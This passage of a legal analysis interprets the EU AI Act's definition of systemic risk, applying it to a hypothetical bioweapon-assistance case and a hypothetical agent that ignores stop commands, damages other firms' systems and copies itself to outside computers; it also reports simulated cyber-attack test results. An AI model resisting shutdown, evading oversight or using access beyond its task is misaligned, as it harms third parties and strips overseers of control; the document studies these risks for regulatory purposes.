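Providers and customers only need to identify the kind of harm an agent could cause, even if they cannot predict whom it will harm. A carmaker that finds a fault in its brakes knows the fault is dangerous without knowing whom the car will hit. In Case B, neither the customer nor the provider could have predicted which firms the agent would damage. But the provider knew that customers could give the agent tools and let it work alone, so it could have asked what an agent that ignored its instructions would do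 with those tools.

The two readings give different answers only in some situations. The table assumes that the other conditions in Article 3(65) are met.

| Once nobody can stop it, the agent ... | Loss of control is itself the harm | Loss of control is a source of harm |
|---|---|---|
| shuts down hospitals or the electricity supply | Covered | Covered, as a harm to public security |
| destroys the computer systems of a few ordinary firms | Covered | Covered if the damage amounts to a harm to safety, or could have been much worse |
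| copies itself to outside computers and does nothing more | Covered | Covered if serious damage later is probable enough |
| ignores a stop command for ten minutes on an isolated test computer | Covered | Not covered, unless the same fault could cause harm outside the test |

The source reading is better. It fits Article 3(2) without stretching the word "harm", and it excludes trivial failures that nobody would call systemic. It also deals sensibly with the example that seems to favour the other reading, an agent that copies itself and then does nothing. People worry about what that agent might do next, and Article 3(2) allows for this because it defines risk partly by the probability of harm. How probable the harm must be, and how good the evidence must be, is a question of foreseeability.

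Under the source reading, the Commission could not establish a systemic risk merely by showing that a model sometimes resists being switched off. It would have to describe a plausible path by which that behaviour could damage health, safety, public security, rights or society as a whole. That path is short for an agent with access to other firms' computer systems, such as the one in Case B, but the Commission would probably fail to find one for a chatbot with no tools that refuses to end a conversation.

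## Are these risks specific to the most capable models?

Even a clear threat to public health or public security is a systemic risk only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Terrorists tried to make biological weapons long before language models existed, and ordinary software has always malfunctioned. A provider could argue that neither catastrophic misuse nor loss of control is specific to its most advanced model. Whether it is right depends on what "specific" means and on how much the newest models add to each danger.

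### Three readings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read the word.

Under the category reading, a type of risk is specific to the most capable models only if weaker models do not pose it at all. Help with bioterrorism would count only if older models gave none. Very few risks would qualify, since older models can already support cyber-attacks, disinformation and bioterrorism to some degree.

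Under the level reading, weaker models can pose the same kind of danger, as long as the risk is significantly higher in the most advanced ones.

Under the capability reading, a risk is specific to the most capable models if it comes from an ability they have, even if hundreds of other models have it too. Writing fluent text is such an ability, so this reading would cover false statements that a model presents as fact.

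Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group like the one in Case A would succeed in one attempt out of 10,000 with help from an old model, and in 20 out of 10,000 with help from the newest. The risk is not specific to the most capable models under the category reading, because the old model also helps, but it is under the level reading, because the newest model makes success 20 times as likely. If both models gave the group the same chance, the risk would not be specific under the level reading either, however many people an attack would kill. Hacker and colleagues accept that a risk that is roughly equal in strong and weak models doesn't count, even if it is high in absolute terms.

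They would prefer a wider definition because they think less advanced models can also do systemic harm, citing image models that produce fake nudes of real people. They still conclude that the level reading prevails.

### Why the level reading fits best

Their first argument relies on Article 3(2), which defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. A risk therefore has a size, which we can compare between two models. This shows that the level reading is possible but not that it is required, because Article 3(2) doesn't define "specific".

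Recital 110 is better evidence against the category reading. It states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", and a risk that increases with capabilities normally exists in a smaller form in weaker models. Its examples also include discriminatory and false content, which old models produce too. If the category reading were right, these examples would not meet the Act's own definition.

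The legislators' explanation of how to classify models, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with the capability reading, since the ability to write a paragraph is not a particularly high capability. The wording still allows for weaker models to pose some systemic risk.

The same recital also includes a model in the class if it has a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". This wording matches a separate test in the November 2023 draft and probably survived by oversight when the negotiators removed that test from the article. It has had some influence. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats bias as a risk that becomes systemic when many people use a model. That is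 hard to reconcile with a requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, but the problem concerns bias much more than weapons or loss of control.

The Guidelines give stronger grounds for rejecting the capability reading than for choosing between the other two. In paragraph 34, the European Commission accepts that a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risks, and providers can use benchmark results to show that their model lacks those capabilities. Benchmarks would be pointless if text generation counted as a high-impact capability, because every language model can generate text.

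Paragraph 34 fits the category reading and the level reading equally well. A model below the top level apparently poses no systemic risk at all, which can be read as support for the category reading, but it would also follow if only the much higher risk in the top models is called "systemic". The Commission was less strict in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from before the Guidelines. It accepted that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks too, for example through their reach or through scaffolding (software built around a model to extend what it can do). Its examples of systemic risk included lower barriers to biological weapons and unintended issues of control over autonomous models. Older models can lower those barriers a little, so the Commission can hardly have had the category reading in mind.

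One detail in the Code fits awkwardly with the level reading, on which a "specific" risk is one that is greater in more capable models. According to Hacker and colleagues' draft of September 2025, an appendix to the Code lists specificity as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, and separately lists dependence on capabilities as a contributing one. On the level reading, the second entry would be partly redundant. But the Code's drafters may simply have copied the wording of Article 3(65) into one list and that of recital 110 into the other, and the Code has little authority over what the Act means.

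The comparison between models has to exclude safeguards. A top model that refuses dangerous requests may be safer in practice than an old model that answers everything. If refusals counted, the risk would stop being specific to the most capable models as soon as providers did what Article 55 requires. Hacker and colleagues make this argument about both weapons and cyber-attacks in their draft, and it agrees with the Commission's position that safeguards cannot take a model out of the class of models with systemic risk.

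The level reading still excludes some risks. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found false references in 40% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. Because the rate falls as models improve, they see only "a narrow road" to treating such errors as a systemic risk, for example if people trust the better model's mistakes more. A provider could make the same argument about weapons or loss of control, so it matters whether the evidence shows each of those risks falling as models improve.

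### How much do the best models add to misuse?

The best evidence on novices is a randomised trial published in 2026, which tested whether AI models helped 153 people with little experience do biological laboratory work. Four of those who could use models from mid-2025 (5.2%) completed the tasks, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%). There was no sign that the models helped people finish, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

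The trial compared models with the internet, but the level reading compares the best models with weaker ones. The result may therefore help the provider in Case A, whose customers lacked expertise, less than it seems to. If mid-2025 models add nothing for novices and a later model adds a lot, the danger is specific to the later model in the strongest sense, and the null result would be the baseline for measuring the increase. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models released this year.

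Developers' statements suggest more help for people who already have skills and money. Anthropic stated in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's internal threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this sort of danger. The assessment concerns a different group from the one in Case A and doesn't measure how much an older model would have helped the same people.

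The evidence on cyber-attacks is closer to the comparison that the level reading needs. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the level above. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared a pre-release version of Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported that month in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they get from someone else. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol.

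The test took place entirely in simulation, so it doesn't show how either model would do against real defenders. But the newer model's rate was more than four times that of an older model that was itself very advanced, and the filters were off, as they should be for this purpose. On the level reading, this is good evidence that the risk of large cyber-attacks is specific to the most capable models.

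For biological weapons, the evidence is good enough to require testing but probably not to prove that a particular model poses a systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers to assess "possible" systemic risks, not only proven ones. A provider can only find out whether its new model gives novices much more help than older ones by testing it. If the provider could skip the test until others had proved the increase, the duty to assess would apply only to risks that others had already assessed.

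### How much do the best models add to loss of control?

The best available measure of autonomy comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long the model runs.

| Model | Date | METR's 50% time horizon |
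|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even with a 20% cut, GPT-5's time horizon would be nearly 50 times GPT-4's. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last figure is only a lower bound.

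These numbers are strong evidence that Case B depends on advanced capabilities. The agent had to work through many steps in computer systems that nobody had prepared it for, and to keep going while two companies tried to stop it. An agent built on GPT-4 that turned against its instructions would most likely have got stuck early on. But time horizons don't measure how hard a model is to stop, and a model could become much better at long tasks without becoming any harder to switch off. Longer time horizons show that an uncontrolled agent could do more damage than before, but they are little evidence of how often control fails.

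Because of that gap, a provider could raise the serious objection that loss of control comes from misalignment, which weak models can have too, and so is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Article 3(65) refers to capabilities, which are what a model can do, whereas misalignment is a tendency, which is what a model is inclined to do. According to Hacker and colleagues' draft, the Code lists 14 capabilities as sources of systemic risk and, separately, ten tendencies (which it calls propensities), including misalignment with human intent.

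A risk can be specific to the most capable models even if its cause is also present in weaker ones. Article 3(65) requires the risk itself to be specific, and Article 3(2) defines risk to include the severity of the harm. Suppose that two models each act against their instructions in one long task out of 1,000. If one can only manage tasks that take a human three minutes, its failures will mostly be a nuisance. If the other can manage tasks that take two working days and has access to company networks, its failures could close a hospital. Both models have the same tendency, but the second poses a far higher risk entirely because of its capabilities. Recital 110 treats a model's autonomy and access to tools as relevant to systemic risk for much the same reason.

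The Code lists evading human oversight as a capability, and a model that is inclined to avoid being switched off but doesn't know how is easy to control. The British tests of Astra measured inclination and skill together, because nobody had asked the models to attack the targets they hit. The test figures don't show how much of the difference between Astra and Sol came from a stronger inclination to attack and how much from greater skill. This hardly matters for Article 3(65) as long as the skill is necessary.

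A better version of the objection is that alignment might improve as models do, as accuracy has. If the newest models turned against their instructions a thousand times less often than older ones, they could pose a lower overall risk despite their greater skill. The level reading would then exclude loss of control, rightly on those facts. Whether the improvement counts depends partly on where it comes from. Filters and monitoring are safeguards, which the comparison ignores. Training that makes a model follow instructions is harder to classify, because it changes the model itself and is part of what makes it useful. The Act doesn't settle this. In practice, the provider would have to test for misalignment to show a very large improvement. The European Commission's page about the Guidelines lists "risks related to loss of control over the model" among systemic risks, without any reservation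 about tendencies.

### Does "most advanced" have a date?

Article 3(64) measures a model against "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", but it does not say as of what date.

On the moving reading, which the European Commission holds, the most advanced models are whichever ones lead at the time. In 2024 the Commission referred to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", and it repeated in the Guidelines that the level is not fixed. On the fixed reading, models are compared with a constant reference point, such as the best models of August 2024, when the Act entered into force.

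Hacker and colleagues defended the fixed reading in their 2025 draft, while accepting that the threshold might rise slightly to reflect fundamental changes in technology. Their main argument was that firms tend to spend less effort maintaining an old model when they release a new one, so the old model may become less safe just as it drops out of the class. They left this discussion out of the published version, although they still criticise the moving target there.

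They also argue that the moving reading undermines the threshold of 10^25 operations. Many models will exceed that number without being among the best of their day, so each of their providers could rebut the presumption, and the threshold would have very little effect.

The wording slightly favours the Commission's reading, because "most advanced" without a date usually means most advanced now. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission adjust the thresholds to keep up with the state of the art, which suggests that the legislators expected the class to change over time. Under the fixed reading, small firms could end up with duties designed for a handful of developers, because models that match the best of August 2024 may be cheap and common in a few years.

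The Guidelines also weaken the view that the class changes as newer models overtake older ones, and they do so more than Hacker and colleagues acknowledge. Under paragraph 39, the European Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", and a provider that disputes the presumption does so with its notification. The procedure for requesting a later reassessment applies to models the Commission has designated by its own decision. These rules don't automatically remove a model from the class when a competitor releases a better one, so an older model could stay in the class for years after it has been overtaken.

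Keeping the model in the class only partly solves the problem, because the date also affects which dangers count. On the fixed reading, a danger that requires capabilities beyond those of August 2024 remains specific to high-impact capabilities, however many models come to pose it. On the moving reading, the danger can stop being specific to those capabilities even while the model stays covered. The provider would still have duties, but they might no longer cover that danger.

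### What happens when open models catch up?

Open models, whose files anyone can download and run, tend to match the leading models' capabilities after some months. A provider could argue that a risk specific to its model in January is no longer specific to it by December, and that the EU should not make it test for capabilities that any attacker can get elsewhere for free.

For loss of control, the trend in METR's figures weakens this argument. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a model six months behind the leaders has about a quarter of their horizon. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a slower doubling time of about four months, which would still give that model only a little more than a third. As long as the best models keep improving this fast,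 the others can match the leaders of six months earlier and still be far behind the current ones. If progress slowed sharply, the gap would close.

Biological weapons are different because the danger may stop growing as models improve. Once a model gives a novice all the help a model can give, a better one adds nothing. If open models reached that point, the newest model might pose no greater risk than they do, and the danger would fail the level reading even though it had become more widespread.

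Under Article 3(64), capabilities that "match" those of the most advanced models also count as high-impact capabilities. An open model that has caught up with them therefore belongs to the same class, and the risk is still specific to the capabilities they share. The argument against specificity works only if models well below the top give an attacker the same help as the best ones.

Even then a court would have good reason to be sceptical. The public would lose protection because a danger had spread, which is a strange result under a law that requires systemic risks to be capable of spreading. The fixed reading avoids this. A judge otherwise inclined towards the moving reading might adopt a version of the fixed one for this purpose, under which a danger that needed top capabilities when it first appeared remains specific to them. The wording of Article 3(65) allows this, because it requires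 the risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities" and does not directly mention the most advanced models. Paragraph 5 of the Guidelines describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models", but that is a paraphrase and is narrower than the text of the Act.

Timing also supports the Commission's position. A provider has to assess its model before release, when open models have usually not caught up, and a firm that releases the first model to offer some dangerous form of help can't rely on what others may release a year later. The argument that open models catch up matters mainly for the continuing duties on older models, and by then the provider will often have done the testing.

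### Are specialised biology models the greater danger?

Some AI models work only on biology and may not be "general-purpose" under the Act. If the most dangerous biological abilities are in those models, a provider of a general-purpose model could argue that the danger of biological weapons is not specific to general-purpose models.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of such a model under the Act. ESM3 is a family of protein design models that work with a protein's sequence, structure and function, and fill in whatever a user leaves out. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The two larger versions, with 7 and 98 billion, are available only through the developer's own service, which has safety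 filters. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgements, that no experiment has confirmed them, and that they compress practical obstacles, such as getting into a laboratory, into a single step. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

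Whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model depends on the meaning of "significant generality" in Article 3(63). Recital 98 supports including it, because it says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as general. Annex XIII, which guides the Commission when it designates models, also mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. However, recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as examples of what a typical general-purpose model generates. The European Commission's Guidelines are more restrictive. Their indicative test requires more than 10^23 operations in training and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, and the Commission gives models of weather or "physical systems" as examples that fall outside. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 does not appear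 to be meaningfully regulated at present.

They may have understated the problem for the downloadable version. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, above the Commission's threshold. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (unit of training data). For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^21, well below the threshold. Their figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the smallest model fails both parts of the test. Paragraph 20 of the Guidelines still lets the Commission treat a model as general-purpose if it "exceptionally" shows enough generality, but that would be hard to show for a tool that handles only proteins.

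Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission either designate ESM3 under a broader interpretation of "generality" or revise the Guidelines, or that legislators amend the Act to allow the designation of models that aren't general-purpose. Amending the Act is the cleanest solution because it doesn't require treating a protein model as capable of a wide range of unrelated tasks.

These points do little to help the provider in Case A. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other general-purpose models, so the natural comparison for "specific" is with weaker general-purpose models. A specialised tool that poses a similar or greater danger is outside that comparison, as a textbook or a corrupt scientist would be. The gap in the Act is a reason to regulate biology models as well, and it would be odd to treat it as a reason to exempt language models.

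The two kinds of model also help different people. ESM3 takes no instructions in human language, and a user needs biological expertise to interpret its output. The group in Case A had no such expertise. It needed plain-language answers to its questions over several months, which a general-purpose model provides. Qureshi and colleagues expect that language models without working safeguards could give novices much of the knowledge they would need to use a tool like ESM3. A general-purpose agent that can operate such tools for a user would further reduce the expertise needed, so better biology models may well increase the risk that the most capable general-purpose models pose.

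## Must the harm reach the EU market and spread along the value chain?

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, and it must also have "a significant impact on the Union market" and be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Neither phrase fits weapons or loss of control well. A biological attack kills people first and harms markets afterwards, and an agent that copies itself to other people's computers can spread without customers.

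### Two routes to the market

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes the two routes in the definition as a model's broad influence and its potential for actual harm.

The Act sets a numerical threshold for the first route only in Annex XIII, which keeps the November 2023 draft's presumption based on 10,000 registered business users. That presumption doesn't govern Article 3(65), but a court looking for guidance on "reach" would probably start there.

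The risk itself must have the impact, so a model's popularity does not make every danger it poses systemic. Reach matters most for faults that are minor in one place but become serious when they occur in thousands of places at once. Suppose 20,000 firms run agents on the model from Case B, and a new version starts to ignore stop commands. Even if no single agent does much damage, all those firms may have to take their agents out of service on the same day.

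Case A depends on the other route, since a few people with one account can start an epidemic.

Under Article 3(65), the relevant impact must be the one that the harm would have if it occurred. The impact may be due to effects that are only "reasonably foreseeable", and an effect that hasn't happened yet cannot already have disrupted a market. So although the definition refers in the present tense to a risk "having" a significant impact, a provider can't conclude that the market must already have suffered.

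### What is the "Union market"?

Hacker and colleagues distinguish two readings of an impact on the Union market. On the economic reading, the market is commerce, and an impact on it means lost output, trade or jobs. On the wide reading, the market is also a legal order that EU law creates and limits, and its rules include fundamental rights, so a grave violation of those rights would affect the market even if nobody lost money. They prefer the wide reading, partly because the Act's aims in Article 1(1) include protecting fundamental rights, and partly because large-scale discrimination may hardly show up in economic data.

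The wide reading makes the market condition almost redundant. If every serious harm to one of the five interests were also an impact on the market, the legislators could have left the condition out. Hacker and colleagues want legislators to delete it, and until then they want guidelines or a new recital to say that the impact need not be purely economic. Yet when they apply the definition to discrimination, they rely on economic effects: biased hiring software keeps workers out of suitable jobs, and biased credit scoring restricts access to capital.

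The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis that also treats market impact as economic disruption, which he assesses separately from harm to society. He finds the word "significant" ambiguous and worries that providers will exploit this by arguing that a serious risk is not quite systemic.

The economic reading is better, but it should cover more than financial loss. The EU treaties describe the internal market as an area without internal frontiers, in which goods, people, services and capital move freely. An event that makes governments close their borders to each other damages that market directly, even if output doesn't fall.

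### The link to Article 114

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The Act relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Parliament and the Council to harmonise national laws to improve the internal market (Recital 3). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, relies on the same article. Another treaty article rules out harmonising national laws for the sake of public health as such, so legislators usually use Article 114 for common rules on dangerous products.

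The Court set limits to this in the first *Tobacco Advertising* judgment (C-376/98, 2000). Germany had challenged a directive that banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship by tobacco companies. The Court annulled it, holding that the treaty does not give the EU a general power to regulate the internal market. A measure must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for that market. Differences between national laws do not justify a measure, and neither does an abstract risk that they will obstruct trade. Any distortion of competition must be appreciable. The ban on tobacco advertising on ashtrays and parasols in hotels, for example, did nothing to help trade between member states. But the Court accepted that public health can be a decisive factor in a law that meets these conditions.

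The market condition in Article 3(65) does not have to be strict to keep the Act within the EU's powers. *Tobacco Advertising* requires the law as a whole to improve the market, for example by replacing 27 sets of national rules with one, but it does not require each danger the law covers to harm the market. The EU's toy safety rules also rest on the internal market power, and they apply to a toy with a loose button without anyone having to show that the toy disturbs trade. The Digital Services Act is an even closer comparison because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, it has the same legal basis and regulates systemic risks without any market condition.

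Article 114 therefore doesn't require a court to set a high threshold. Article 1(1), as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, says the Act's purpose is both to improve the internal market and to ensure a "high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. A court that considered both aims would require a real effect on the market but would have no reason to require a market collapse.

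### How much would a pandemic do to the market?

Covid-19 provides a rough measure for the worst version of Case A. Eurostat estimates that the EU's real output fell by about 6% in 2020, or roughly EUR 840 billion in an economy of about EUR 14 trillion. Output fell by a little over 4% in 2009, during the financial crisis. That crisis did much to bring systemic risk into EU law, so it would be strange to call a larger shock insignificant. Member states also brought back checks at their internal borders in 2020, and some, including France and Germany, restricted exports of masks.

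The comparison isn't exact, because part of the fall came from lockdowns rather than illness, and a weapon made by a small group might infect far fewer people. But an attack with one hundredth of the economic effect would still cost more than EUR 8 billion. The risk isn't trivial even if the probability is low. If 20 attempts in 10,000 succeeded (the invented figure used earlier) and each success cost EUR 840 billion, the expected loss would be about EUR 1.7 billion per attempt. These sums exclude deaths, so market effects are a poor measure of a pandemic's harm, but a pandemic clearly meets the condition.

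A toxin attack that killed ten people in one building would probably not meet this requirement, but the provider can't count on the harm being that limited, just as it can't for public security.

Case B is closer to the threshold. The NotPetya malware of June 2017 entered through updates to an accounting program used in Ukraine, then spread by itself through company networks in many countries, damaging companies that nobody meant to hit. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its own losses at USD 200 million to 300 million, and estimates of the worldwide damage reached about USD 10 billion. A loss on that scale, with ports and factories at a standstill, should count as a significant impact on the Union market. The agent in Case B damaged only some firms. If the harm could not have spread further, the condition would probably not be met, unless the model's reach made the same fault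 likely in many other places. If the agent could have moved from one network to the next as NotPetya did, the condition would be met even though the agent stopped early.

### What if the catastrophe happens outside the EU?

Article 3(65) does not restrict where a danger begins. Covid-19 began in China and NotPetya in Ukraine, and both reached the EU. The group in Case A could work anywhere, as long as the provider has placed the model on the EU market and the consequences could reach that market.

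A disaster entirely outside the EU could also damage its market. For example, an attack on a foreign port or chip factory might stop production in Europe for months. Read literally, the definition covers this, because it requires an impact on the Union market but doesn't require the people harmed to be in the Union. But Article 1(1) refers to harmful effects "in the Union", and Article 55 to systemic risks "at Union level". A court could satisfy both articles by treating the damage to European industry as the effect at Union level, though it might hesitate if the only injuries were abroad.

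The most uncomfortable example is an attack that kills several hundred people in a distant city but has no noticeable effect in Europe, and so no significant impact on the Union market. A provider could rarely use this to exclude a risk, because a model that helps someone attack a distant city usually helps someone attack Lyon as well. The provider could exclude only a danger tied to one place, such as an attack that works solely against the unusual control system of a single foreign dam.

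### What has to spread?

The Act does not define "value chain", but Article 25, on responsibilities along the AI value chain, covers the businesses that supply, sell and use AI systems. Hacker and colleagues therefore read the last part of Article 3(65) as referring to "vertical" spread, from a model into the services and applications that other firms build on it. They contrast this with the "horizontal" spread among users that the Digital Services Act addresses. Carey reads the words more loosely, equating the value chain with the entire AI ecosystem. Karathanasis, in the Chair AI Regulation's summary, treats propagation as spread from one application or sector across interconnected systems.

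On the vertical reading, which fits the words best, both cases look doubtful only if the harm itself, and not just the risk, has to spread along the value chain. The doubt arises because an infection spreads from person to person, not from a software company to its customers, and because the firms in Case B had nothing to do with the task and may never have bought anything that contained the model.

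In the English text, "that can be propagated" could describe the risk, its impact on the market, or the negative effects on health and the other interests. Hacker and colleagues quote the passage as "and that can be propagated", which would make the phrase clearly describe the risk, but the official English text has no "and" there.

The grammar of the French and German versions gives more evidence of what can spread along the value chain. The French version in the Official Journal (European Union, 2024) uses "propagé", a masculine singular form that agrees with the word for risk ("risque") but not with the feminine word for impact ("incidence") or the plural word for effects ("effets"). The German version, reproduced in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (Ukrow, 2025), uses a relative clause with a plural verb ("die sich ... verbreiten können"). That clause cannot refer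 to the word for risk ("Risiko"), which is singular. It directly follows the phrase for a significant impact on the Union market, in which the word for impact ("Auswirkungen") is plural.

| Version | Form of the clause | What has to be able to spread |
|---|---|---|
| English | Fits singular and plural | The risk, the impact or the effects |
| French | Masculine singular | The risk |
| German | Plural | The impact, or less naturally the effects |

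The German text is also stricter in that it refers to the "entire" value chain ("die gesamte Wertschöpfungskette"). A provider could argue that the impact has to reach every link, from the firms that build products on the model to the people who use them.

Both versions, however, express "their reach" with a possessive that cannot refer to the singular word for risk. This confirms that "their" refers to the models or their capabilities.

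### How the Court deals with diverging versions

All the official language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so the Court could not prefer the English text just because the negotiators worked mostly in English. It held in *Erich Stauder v City of Ulm* (Case 29/69, 1969) that nobody may consider one version in isolation, and that the legislator's real intention and aim matter. In that case, the German text required people on welfare to present a coupon showing their name to get cheap butter, while other versions required only some way of identifying the holder. The Court chose the less intrusive requirement, even though the German wording was clear. A judgment excerpted on the legal database vLex cites two cases from 2013 and 2014 for the same principle.

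When the language versions of an EU provision really conflict, the Court of Justice interprets it "by reference to the purpose and general scheme of the rules" (*Bouchereau*, Case 30/77, 1977, as quoted on Mondaq, a website for legal articles). Counting how many languages support each reading is not enough.

The structure of Chapter V supports the French version. Article 55 places its duties on the provider, at the top of the value chain, because every product built on the model can inherit its faults, and the firms further down usually cannot test or change the model themselves. The risk passes down to them. Recital 110 also supports this reading, since it mentions chemical and biological weapons and models that copy themselves. These examples could hardly ever meet the definition the recital explains if the harm itself had to travel from the provider to its customers.

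The purpose clause also favours the French version, because a law that aims at a high level of protection for health and safety should not treat a deadly epidemic differently depending on whether the damage passes through software companies. A provider could object that the French version makes the condition too easy to meet, since every general-purpose model can, by definition, become part of many other products. The condition is easy to meet for dangers that come from the model itself, but it still excludes a danger that stays with one business, such as a badly secured laboratory or a customer's faulty software that would misbehave with any model.

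In Case A, the dangerous help comes from the model, so every product that gives access to the same capabilities can offer it to users. The risk can therefore spread at scale, even though only one group used the help for a weapon. It doesn't matter whether that group had an account with the provider or used another firm's chatbot. The risk would still meet the definition if the provider supplied the model only to a few vetted customers, though that would be the provider's best counterargument. The definition requires only that the risk "can" spread, and the provider could widen access at any time. Restricting access is also a safeguard, like a filter, and the Commission doesn't accept that safeguards remove a risk from the definition.

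Even the German reading might cover Case A. If investigators traced an epidemic to the model, the provider would probably have to withdraw it, and every product that depended on the model would stop working. The market impact would then also spread along the value chain, although this is a roundabout reason for regulating biological weapons.

Case B depends on why the agent failed. If the customer had written faulty control software that ignored stop commands from any model, the fault would remain with that customer. If the model itself had learned to work around attempts to stop it, other customers who gave it similar tools would face the same danger. The Commission could test this by checking whether the model still resisted being stopped in a different setup.

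The same reasoning covers a model that copies itself to outside computers. The copying alone does not meet the condition, because nobody supplied the copies to anyone and so they are not part of any value chain. But every deployment of the model has the ability and inclination to copy itself, so the risk spreads along the value chain through those deployments before any copy escapes. A model that escapes before its provider has supplied it to anyone is harder to fit into the definition.

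## Is loss of control a reasonably foreseeable risk or a hypothetical one?

People have tried to build weapons of mass destruction without AI, so an attempt with AI is foreseeable. Loss of control, however, was for a long time mainly a subject for novelists and philosophers, and a provider could argue that the law does not require it to test for a fictional risk. Article 3(65) covers only negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so the Commission has to show that the harm in Case B was more than hypothetical.

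The Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable", although it uses the phrase elsewhere. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify reasonably foreseeable risks, and Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to include misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems.

A risk can be foreseeable without being likely, just as a hotel owner can foresee a fire even though most hotels never burn down. Likelihood is assessed separately, because Article 3(2) defines risk partly by probability. The word "reasonably" suggests an objective standard, based on what a competent provider would expect from the information available at the time, whatever its own staff believed. A danger that was conjecture when a provider released one model may therefore be foreseeable by the time it releases the next. Because the duties under Article 55 continue after release, the provider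 then has to consider that danger for the older model too.

No EU court appears to have interpreted "reasonably foreseeable" in the AI Act. The nearest guidance comes from cases on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a danger before scientists have established that it is real.

### Where EU judges draw the line

In 1996, the Commission banned exports of British beef after scientists found a probable but unproven link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal brain disease in humans. The Court of Justice upheld the ban two years later, holding that EU institutions may protect people without waiting until the reality and seriousness of a risk become fully apparent.

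*Pfizer* (T-13/99, 2002) concerned how little evidence can justify a precautionary measure. The Council had banned several antibiotics in animal feed because bacteria in farm animals might become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in humans. Pfizer, which made one of the antibiotics, sued. The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban and set out the conditions for precautionary measures, according to a European Court of Justice press release (2002).

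The judges held that an authority must first assess the risk, but that the assessment need not supply conclusive evidence that the danger is real or of how serious it would be. The authority cannot, however, rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The Council won even though its scientific advisers had seen no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the alarm.

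The Court of Justice applied the same test in *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003), after Italy suspended trade in certain foods made from genetically modified maize. A state cannot justify such a measure with reasons "of a general nature", but evidence of a specific risk is enough. The state may act even if poor data make a full risk assessment impossible, as long as the most reliable evidence and the latest international research reasonably support the measure. The Court left the Italian judges to apply this test to the maize. The General Court cited the judgment in 2024, in a passage about authorities that aim for "zero risk".

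For loss of control, these cases mean that the Commission doesn't need proof or agreement among experts, but it does need evidence about this particular danger. General unease about powerful technology would not be enough.

### From product bans to a duty to assess

According to Dąbrowska's *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*, *Monsanto* was the first case in which the Court directly applied the precautionary principle to a member state's power to provisionally prohibit marketing. *Pfizer* also concerned a ban. Article 55 is less restrictive, since a provider that has to test its model can usually still sell it.

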